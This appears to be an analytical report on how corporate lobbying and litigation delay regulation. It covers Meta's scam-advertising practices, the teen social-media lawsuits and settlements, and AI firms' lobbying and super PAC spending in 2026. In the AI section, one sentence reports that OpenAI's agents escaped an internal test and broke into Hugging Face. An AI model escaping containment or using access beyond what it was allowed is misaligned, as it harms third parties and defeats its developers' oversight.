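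In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Uren compares this with the $16 billion problem, but the limit covered only half a year, so a fairer comparison is with about $8 billion, and the limit is still less than 2% of that. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Scam advertisements may have declined, but Meta's safety staff had estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, so some users may have stopped reporting scams.

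Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more. Chinese companies spent about $18 billion in 2024 on Meta ads aimed at people in other countries, and Meta calculated that 19% of this came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue were worth about $1.8 billion a year. After what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

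### The playbook against verification

Many regulators want Meta to verify every advertiser's identity before running their ads, as banks do with new customers. Google began phasing in such checks in 2020 and says it has now verified more than 90% of its advertisers. According to internal documents described in a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management, Meta believed that verification would reduce scams and that it could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. It estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost from advertisers who failed the check.

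A loss of 4.8% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion would be about $7.9 billion a year, or nearly $22 million a day. Meta spends roughly as much on federal lobbying in the United States in a year as it would lose in one day. These losses are upper limits, and Meta would lose less if honest advertisers completed the check. But even a short delay to a worldwide rule would be worth a lot to the company.

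Meta adopted what its staff called a "reactive only" stance, which meant verifying all advertisers only where the law required it. Staff wrote a "general global playbook" for dealing with governments that were considering such a law. Under this plan, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme about a year before the expected rule and ask for time to let it work. After six months, it would require verification from new and risky advertisers to gain more time. If the government still made verification compulsory for all advertisers, Meta would ask for an extension.

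The playbook also covered what regulators could see in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements, which officials in Japan were using to look for scams. In 2024 Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Stone replied that Meta removed these advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so there really were fewer scams. That is true of the advertisements staff found, but regulators cannot use search results that Meta has cleaned in advance to judge how common scams are elsewhere on the platform.

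Japan did not make verification compulsory. A prominent legislator had said that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, which suggests that the clean-up reduced political pressure for regulation. No document shows that Japan would have passed a law without the clean-up.

The evidence from Hong Kong is weaker. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues in July 2025 that "skillful negotiations" had persuaded regulators to relax rules that would have forced financial advertisers to verify themselves. The regulators said they had no authority to impose such a requirement, so the lobbyist may have been claiming credit for stopping a rule that they could not have imposed.

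### Taiwan's fines

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and regulators agreed. Still dissatisfied months later, they extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024 and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its total profits in Taiwan, which would make leaving the market cheaper than disobeying, and the company complied.

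Taiwan's ministry of digital affairs said that over the following year investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. These declines can't all be attributed to verification, because the government had also built an AI system to scan advertisements and opened a portal where citizens could report them. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. The tests may have missed slower effects, such as scammers giving up on a market, so the long-term effect of verification alone could be larger.

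The size of the fine seems to have made the difference. Before the new rules, about $342 million a year of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. If verification had removed 29% of that, a six-month delay would have preserved about $50 million of Meta's revenue, which fewer than 280 fines of $180,000 would have cancelled out. A single $1 billion penalty set against Meta's worldwide scam revenue has no such effect, because the company can earn more by continuing to run scam ads. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

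Taiwan's success moved part of the problem to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, so Meta recovered much of the revenue. Staff warned that the harm would move too, and that regulators in those countries might then demand verification. DuPont wanted a worldwide limit on CFCs because it would bind foreign competitors. Meta had the opposite interest because a worldwide verification rule, a prospect its staff called a "black swan", would leave it nowhere to show the rejected advertisements.

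The extension Meta won in Taiwan probably delayed the stricter rules by several months. Its playbook shows that it aimed to gain at least six months per country in other countries, but nobody has shown how often it succeeded. Meta also planned to announce verification of all advertisers in early 2025, partly to set its own terms, but cancelled the announcement for reasons the documents do not give.

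Greater liability could change this calculation. Meta estimated that proposals to make it pay for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than its annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements.

### From the leaked research to the states' lawsuit

Instagram's effect on teenagers became a political issue in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta). According to one slide, Instagram made "body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The figure referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook said the survey was small and was not meant to measure cause and effect. It added that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things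 worse.

Haugen's documents showed that Meta had studied how its products affected users' mental health and kept the results to itself. In later court filings, plaintiffs made the more serious accusation that Meta had ended a 2020 research project instead of publishing its findings. In the experiment, they said, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. This objection is reasonable, but because only Meta holds the data, it can decide which flawed studies the public gets to read.

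Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. They accused it of designing features to addict children, misleading the public about the danger, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The features included endless scrolling, constant notifications and visible counts of "likes".

The focus on design was partly a way around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under this 1996 law, an online service is generally not liable for what its users post. A parent who sues because Instagram showed a child another user's post about self-harm is therefore likely to lose. A lawsuit over how Meta built the product, or what it told the public about it, has a better chance. Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, so Meta had no part in creating this obstacle, although the industry has since lobbied to keep it.

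### The dispute over cause

Researchers agree that depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose sharply after about 2012, when smartphones and social media were spreading. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues that social media was a major cause, especially for girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has replied that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. She thinks teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

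Large surveys tend to support the sceptics. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the published research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Earlier that year, the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had warned that there was also not enough evidence to call social media safe for children.

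Studies that can separate cause from effect have found some harm, but mostly in adults. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. Those students were older than the teenagers in the lawsuits and used a much simpler product. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published in 2020, adults who gave up Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better.

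A small average effect could still hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a product lowers well-being by one standard deviation, a large drop, in 5% of its users and doesn't affect the rest. The average fall is only 0.05 standard deviations, which would count as negligible in most surveys. If 20 million teenagers used the product, a million of them would be much worse off. The available studies can't rule out such a pattern, but they don't show that it is happening.

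When states sued the tobacco companies, the evidence on smoking was much clearer than the evidence on social media. Legislators and judges could therefore hesitate over social media in good faith, and some of the delay in correction would have occurred without any political spending. Meta's position would be stronger if it had given outside researchers the data they needed to settle the question.

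### The verdicts and the settlement of 2026

The first large defeats came in 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known in court as KGM and awarded her $6 million. The verdict, which is under appeal, came in a test case for thousands of others. The guaranteed part of Meta's later settlement with the states equals roughly 2,100 verdicts of that size.

In March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about young users' safety and ordered it to pay New Mexico $375 million. After a second phase of the trial, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for teenagers' mental health, bringing the total to $942 million. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026).

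The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg had to testify. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that the settlement covers 48 states, all except Florida and New Mexico. Meta guaranteed about $12.7 billion over ten years and agreed to pay up to $5.3 billion more if TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. It admitted no wrongdoing. Four of the states had been expected to ask for nearly $200 billion at trial, although the $25 billion judgment in New Mexico shows that a judge may award far less than the law permits.

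The settlement restricts how American teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* describes a combined limit of two hours a day, which parents can extend, and a default block on most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide "like" counts. Teenagers can choose a feed in date order, but Meta may keep its personalised recommendations and targeted advertising. The limits will not apply to teenagers whom Meta's age checks mistake for adults.

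It is too early to call this a correction. The limits could reduce the harm substantially if heavy use and late nights cause most of it, but they may not if the recommendations are the main cause. The settlement also still needed court approval in early November, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

Under its settlement with the states, Meta owes another $530 million a year for ten years if TikTok and YouTube accept the same restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* argues that this gives Meta a reason to lobby them to accept, but the payment by itself gives Meta a reason not to. Meta might still want them to accept, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. That would justify the extra payment only if Meta expected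 to lose more than this to its rivals. The states have a clear reason to pursue both companies. Unlike the 1998 tobacco settlement, this one does not pay the states less if people use the product less.

The table compares these sums with Meta's 2025 net profit of about $60 billion, or $166 million a day. An unusually large tax charge reduced profit that year, so the sums would be smaller relative to a normal year's profit.

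| Case | Amount | Equivalent in Meta's 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict (shared with YouTube) | $6 million | less than an hour |
| New Mexico child safety judgments | $942 million | 6 days |
| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12.7 billion over ten years | 77 days, or 8 days a year |
| Settlement with the states, maximum | $18 billion over ten years | 109 days, or 11 days a year |
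| New Mexico privacy penalty | $25 billion | 151 days |

The settlement costs Meta less than its headline total because the payments are spread over ten years. At 5% interest, $1.27 billion a year for ten years is worth about $9.8 billion today, close to the $9.89 billion charge that Meta (2026) recorded for the third quarter. The charge cut Meta's profit for the quarter roughly in half, to $9.86 billion. Meta puts the maximum payment at about $18.59 billion, slightly more than the press reported.

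A better comparison might be with what Meta earns from teenagers. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard and elsewhere estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion from American users aged 13 to 17 in 2022. They used surveys and market research because Meta does not publish the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, the guaranteed payments take about a third of that income each year, and Meta can keep its teenage users and the other two thirds.

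About 1,200 lawsuits by school districts remain, Florida intends to go to trial, and Meta's finance chief told analysts in October that several youth-related trials were due in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*.

### The $25 billion privacy penalty

On October 21, 2026, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading users about privacy and about how it handled hate speech and misinformation. This is the largest judgment against Meta, and it does not concern scam advertisements or teenagers' mental health. The state had sued in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent.

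*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) explains how the sum became so large. A jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta were misleading. For each misleading statement, it counted one violation per person in the state who was in the audience, for a total of more than 43 million. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or more than $219 billion in total, which the judge reduced. The fines Taiwan threatened had also grown with the number of scam advertisements.

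Meta has not paid the $25 billion New Mexico penalty. It had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion and says it is confident of winning on appeal. Interest builds up in the meantime, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, but a higher court could reduce the number of violations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that the company has set money aside without disclosing how much. Its share price rose about 2% after the ruling, so investors may not expect the full amount to be upheld.

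Other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in August for a total of $459 million. New Mexico took a much greater risk of getting nothing by going to trial alone, but it will have gained far more than it would have by settling if it ends up with even a tenth of its award.

### Lobbying and the Kids Online Safety Act

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. At that pace, it would spend about $24 million a year, which is less than four hours of its profit. The total covers every subject Meta lobbies on, including AI, so the amount it spends on lobbying about child safety is unknown.

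Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying between January and March. They would probably have done most of this lobbying even without the court defeats that the title implies they were reacting to, since the first New Mexico verdict came only in March.

Meta's direct contributions to politicians are small. Its political action committee gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, an average of about $4,500 each, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. The committee split the money almost evenly between the parties. Since 2025 Meta has also funded political committees that spend on state elections, mainly over AI rules. Access to politicians can also bring influence at almost no cost. In March 2026 Zuckerberg had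 a meeting in the office of John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as a photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows.

The main federal bill on teenagers and social media is the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in February 2022. It would give platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety among minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders did not bring it to a vote that year, saying they were worried about free speech.

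That September, a day before a House committee considered the bill, Instagram announced "teen accounts" with stricter default settings. Tobacco companies had also used voluntary measures to discourage binding ones, but they expected their measures to fail. Teen accounts changed how Instagram worked for many users, and their existence does not show that Meta expected them to fail.

The House passed its own bill on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117. It would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms but omits the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A late compromise on pre-emption would let states keep stricter laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*). Critics say companies could still use the bill's weaker standard to defend themselves in court. Free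 speech groups oppose the bill because they think it gives officials too much power over how people communicate.

A Senate committee unanimously approved the stronger bill on August 5, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. On September 30, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote. Any senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, one of the three who had voted against the bill in 2024, did so. Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress on November 3 to pass the Senate version, but it had not become law by early November. Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

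### How much delay Meta's money can explain

Nearly five years passed between the disclosures of September 2021 and the settlement, which is short compared with the lags for lead and tobacco. The House is the most obvious place to look for added delay, because the Kids Online Safety Act stalled there after almost every senator had voted for it. Meta and its trade association, NetChoice, opposed the bill, and they probably influenced at least some House members.

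But some groups opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to Meta's money. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid being sued. Some conservatives and some gay and transgender groups each feared that officials would use the duty of care against their views. The lobbying may have been decisive for House leaders, but no published evidence shows whether they would have refused without it.

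An earlier House vote might not have helped Instagram's users much sooner. The Senate's bill gave platforms 18 months to prepare, so if the House had passed it in December 2024, the duty of care would have started around June 2026, two months before Meta settled. NetChoice would almost certainly have sued to block the duty. The delay matters more for teenagers on platforms that have not settled.

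Delays caused by lawsuits are easier to date. California passed a law in 2022 that required online services to consider children's interests when designing products. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023, ten months before it was due to take effect. After an appeal, she blocked it again in March 2025. Industry money paid for the lawsuit and, in that sense, for the delay. But the judge found that the law probably violated First Amendment protections of free speech. If she was right, the lawsuit stopped an unlawful rule, and the time should not be counted as delay caused by Meta's political influence.

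Australia, whose constitution has no equivalent of the First Amendment, offers a rough comparison. In November 2024, its government introduced a bill to ban social media accounts for children under 16. Meta asked Parliament to wait for the results of an age-checking technology trial, but Parliament passed the law within about a week, and it took effect in December 2025. The platforms were the same and the science was just as divided, so much of the longer American delay probably comes from American courts and the division of power in Congress. Meta's spending may have delayed legislation more in the United States because those institutions gave the company more chances to block it.

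## AI companies' political spending, 2023 to 2026

Companies that develop or sell AI systems disagree with their critics and with one another about how much harm current AI products do, and about whether the rules some of these companies have opposed would have reduced that harm.

AI has already done some harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has admitted this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Critics also worry about lost jobs, higher electricity bills and loneliness, and some fear that AI could kill huge numbers of people. That last fear is a prediction, as ozone loss was in 1974. But Molina and Rowland could calculate how CFCs would cause ozone loss, and nobody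 can do a comparable calculation for an AI catastrophe, so there is no agreed date from which to measure a correction lag.

The value of the rules is uncertain because many of them would not restrict what companies can sell, and mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Such a law is a correction, in the sense used here, only if publicity makes companies act more safely. The first of these laws took effect in January 2026, too recently to tell whether publicity has this effect.

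### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, about half of it in 2026, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Large technology companies that also develop AI still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The table combines second-quarter figures from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) with third-quarter figures from Infobae and Gold.

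| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The third-quarter figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI add up to $5.8 million, but POGO puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method. That method makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why totals drawn from the same reports would differ. POGO may have included additional reports, such as those of outside lobbying firms.

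None of these totals measures money spent on delay. Anthropic's disclosure lists children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's includes cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company has to disclose the subject but not which side it took. Anthropic has supported some rules that other companies oppose.

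Anthropic and OpenAI spend very little on lobbying compared with their revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the $5.6 million it spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 equals about 45 minutes of revenue. OpenAI's $3.75 million equals about 50 minutes, based on press reports the same month that its revenue was running at $40 billion a year. Revenue is not profit, and both companies spend enormous amounts on computing, but either could spend ten times as much on lobbying without straining its budget.

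### Leading the Future and Public First

Much more money went into the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs founded in August 2025, wants one federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. The network copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of federal filings. Leading the Future has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans. Two former members of Congress founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants stricter rules and also has a separate arm for each party.

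Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million, NDTV Profit reported. The tracker shows only $37.3 million of Leading the Future's money going to federal races. The rest presumably paid for state races, issue advertisements and running costs. The same dollar is easy to count twice because the main committee passes most of its money to other committees. They received $47 million of the $52 million it had paid out by mid-October, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026).

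Of these two networks, the one that favours regulation spent more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about them when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". A third group, Tomorrow Together, spent another $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

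Steinhauser's claim is closer to the truth if it includes technology billionaires' other donations. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, put more than $445 million into the elections. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But these donors have many interests besides AI, and the totals don't show how much of the money was related to it.

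### Investors' money and product revenue

Leading the Future's main committee raised $75.1 million, and four people gave $75 million of it. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm owns a large stake in OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, 2026), gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. AI companies gave the committee very little. The whole campaign cost $54 million, an amount equal to about 12 hours of OpenAI's revenue.

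Cigarette sales paid for the defence of cigarettes, whereas AI donors are mostly spending existing wealth to protect profits they expect later. An investor who owns 1% of a $1 trillion company would lose $250 million if a law cut the company's value by 2.5%. A $25 million donation would therefore break even if it had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the law. This is true even if the company has never made a profit, so investors can fund political resistance long before anyone knows how harmful a product is. They can also stop quickly if they lose confidence in the company or the campaign.

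The public record may omit much of the money. In January 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its filing showed $50.3 million, NOTUS (2026) reported. The difference could be pledges or money given to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

Anthropic's contribution is closer to product revenue paying for politics, though the company also has investors' money to spend. It gave at least $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the group not spend the money on elections. The condition may have had little effect, because the gift could free the group to spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own. If stricter rules would reduce harm, Anthropic's contribution is a case of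 a company's income helping to speed up a correction.

### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran for a House seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and promptly report safety incidents. Bores was the main target of Leading the Future, which *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

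Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Other groups brought the total on his side to $19 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). One of these other groups got most of its money from two AI safety employees, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

The advertisements against Bores attacked him for his links to technology billionaires rather than arguing that AI needed fewer rules. One of those billionaires was Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster whose super PAC had spent $100,000 on Bores's first campaign. One advertisement included the question of whether this was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". R.J. Reynolds had also found it easier to win support by leaving its product out of the argument.

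Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future's money probably did not decide the race. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had contributed $10 million to support him. Spending for Lasher or against Bores, including Bloomberg's money, came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores.

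Lasher told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and promised much the same AI rules as Bores, so Leading the Future gained no obvious ally in Congress. It may have deterred other politicians from sponsoring AI bills. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who sponsors an AI bill now has reason to fear $8 million of hostile advertising, but might also hope for $19 million of support. It is therefore unclear whether the race made other politicians more or less willing to sponsor such bills.

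Leading the Future also lost some of its funding because of the fight. OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again.

### South Carolina and the safe seats

Leading the Future's largest spending on a close general election race supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham began to look vulnerable in the final weeks of the campaign, when groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

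Graham lost despite the groups' spending, but the spending may not have hurt her. The groups stepped in because she was already in trouble, and Democrats were gaining seats across the country. Comparing candidates who got such last-minute help with those who didn't might therefore wrongly suggest that the help causes candidates to lose.

Win rates are a misleading measure of the spending's influence, because a group can achieve a high rate by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). A group that backed 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and eight candidates with a 50% chance should expect about 43 wins even if its money had no effect. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct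 spending went to contested general-election races.

The networks had a better chance of changing results in the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million, mostly on competitive races. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman who helps lead House Democrats' work on AI, narrowly won hers with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First group, which could plausibly have decided the race. Al Olszewski, a Montana Republican, blamed his defeat on $877,000 of advertisements from Leading the Future's network, but he lost by 30 points, and advertising alone probably doesn't explain a margin that large.

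Supporting safe candidates can still make sense because the winners may be more willing to take a donor's calls, but they may not do what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and he then publicly backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

### The backlash

Two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Yet in June, Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. AI may have become much more important to them in five months, or the exit poll may have exaggerated its importance by asking about it directly.

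Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First supported Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI bills and will both serve in the new House. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so many of these candidates would have won anyway. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

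The spending became a reason to attack the industry. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November the Democratic Party adopted a rule requiring candidates who want to join its 2028 presidential debates to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups. If political spending makes voters demand regulation, the *d* in the earlier model of delay becomes negative, and each year of spending brings the correction closer. One election is too little evidence to show that this has happened.

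### Delayed and weakened rules

Several AI rules have arrived late or in weaker form since 2024.

| Rule | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025 | 1 year for the parts that survived |
| New York's RAISE Act | Amendments moved its start from about March 2026 to January 2027 | About 9 months |
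| Colorado's AI Act | Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it | 5 months, and the testing duties are gone |
| Utah's HB 286 | It stalled in the state senate in early 2026 | At least 1 year |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | The EU moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months |

Leading the Future can't have caused the first of these delays, the veto of California's SB 1047, because it was founded eleven months later. Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom had his own reason to protect the state's fastest-growing industry, so he might have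 vetoed the bill without any lobbying. A later bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and Anthropic endorsed it.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Technology companies had lobbied for weaker rules, but no public record shows which changes they won and which she would have wanted anyway.

Colorado offers the clearest link to a company. Its 2024 law aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued to block it. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements".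 But Governor Jared Polis had doubted the law since he signed it, and many businesses outside the AI industry would have had to comply with it.

The White House was the main known opponent of Utah's HB 286, an AI bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026 it wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent. No public record ties the letter to industry money, although AI executives and investors are among Trump's donors. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

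In July 2025, dozens of companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. The EU delayed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by a year. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to follow were not ready. This was true, and the rules would have been difficult to enforce without them. The companies' request probably made it easier to agree on a long delay, but some delay was likely even without it.

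Industry lobbying sometimes fails. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Attempts to override state laws

Federal pre-emption could cause far more delay than any veto because it would block many state laws at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

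In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers objected. Fiefia said at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In July, the draft's two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

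Two weeks after the election, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed changing it to what she called "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. This is a large retreat from the ten-year ban. The backlash and the Democrats' new majorities are both possible explanations.

Congress has not yet pre-empted any state AI law, so these attempts have caused no delay that can be measured in months. They may have discouraged some states from legislating and encouraged others to act while they still could. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025.

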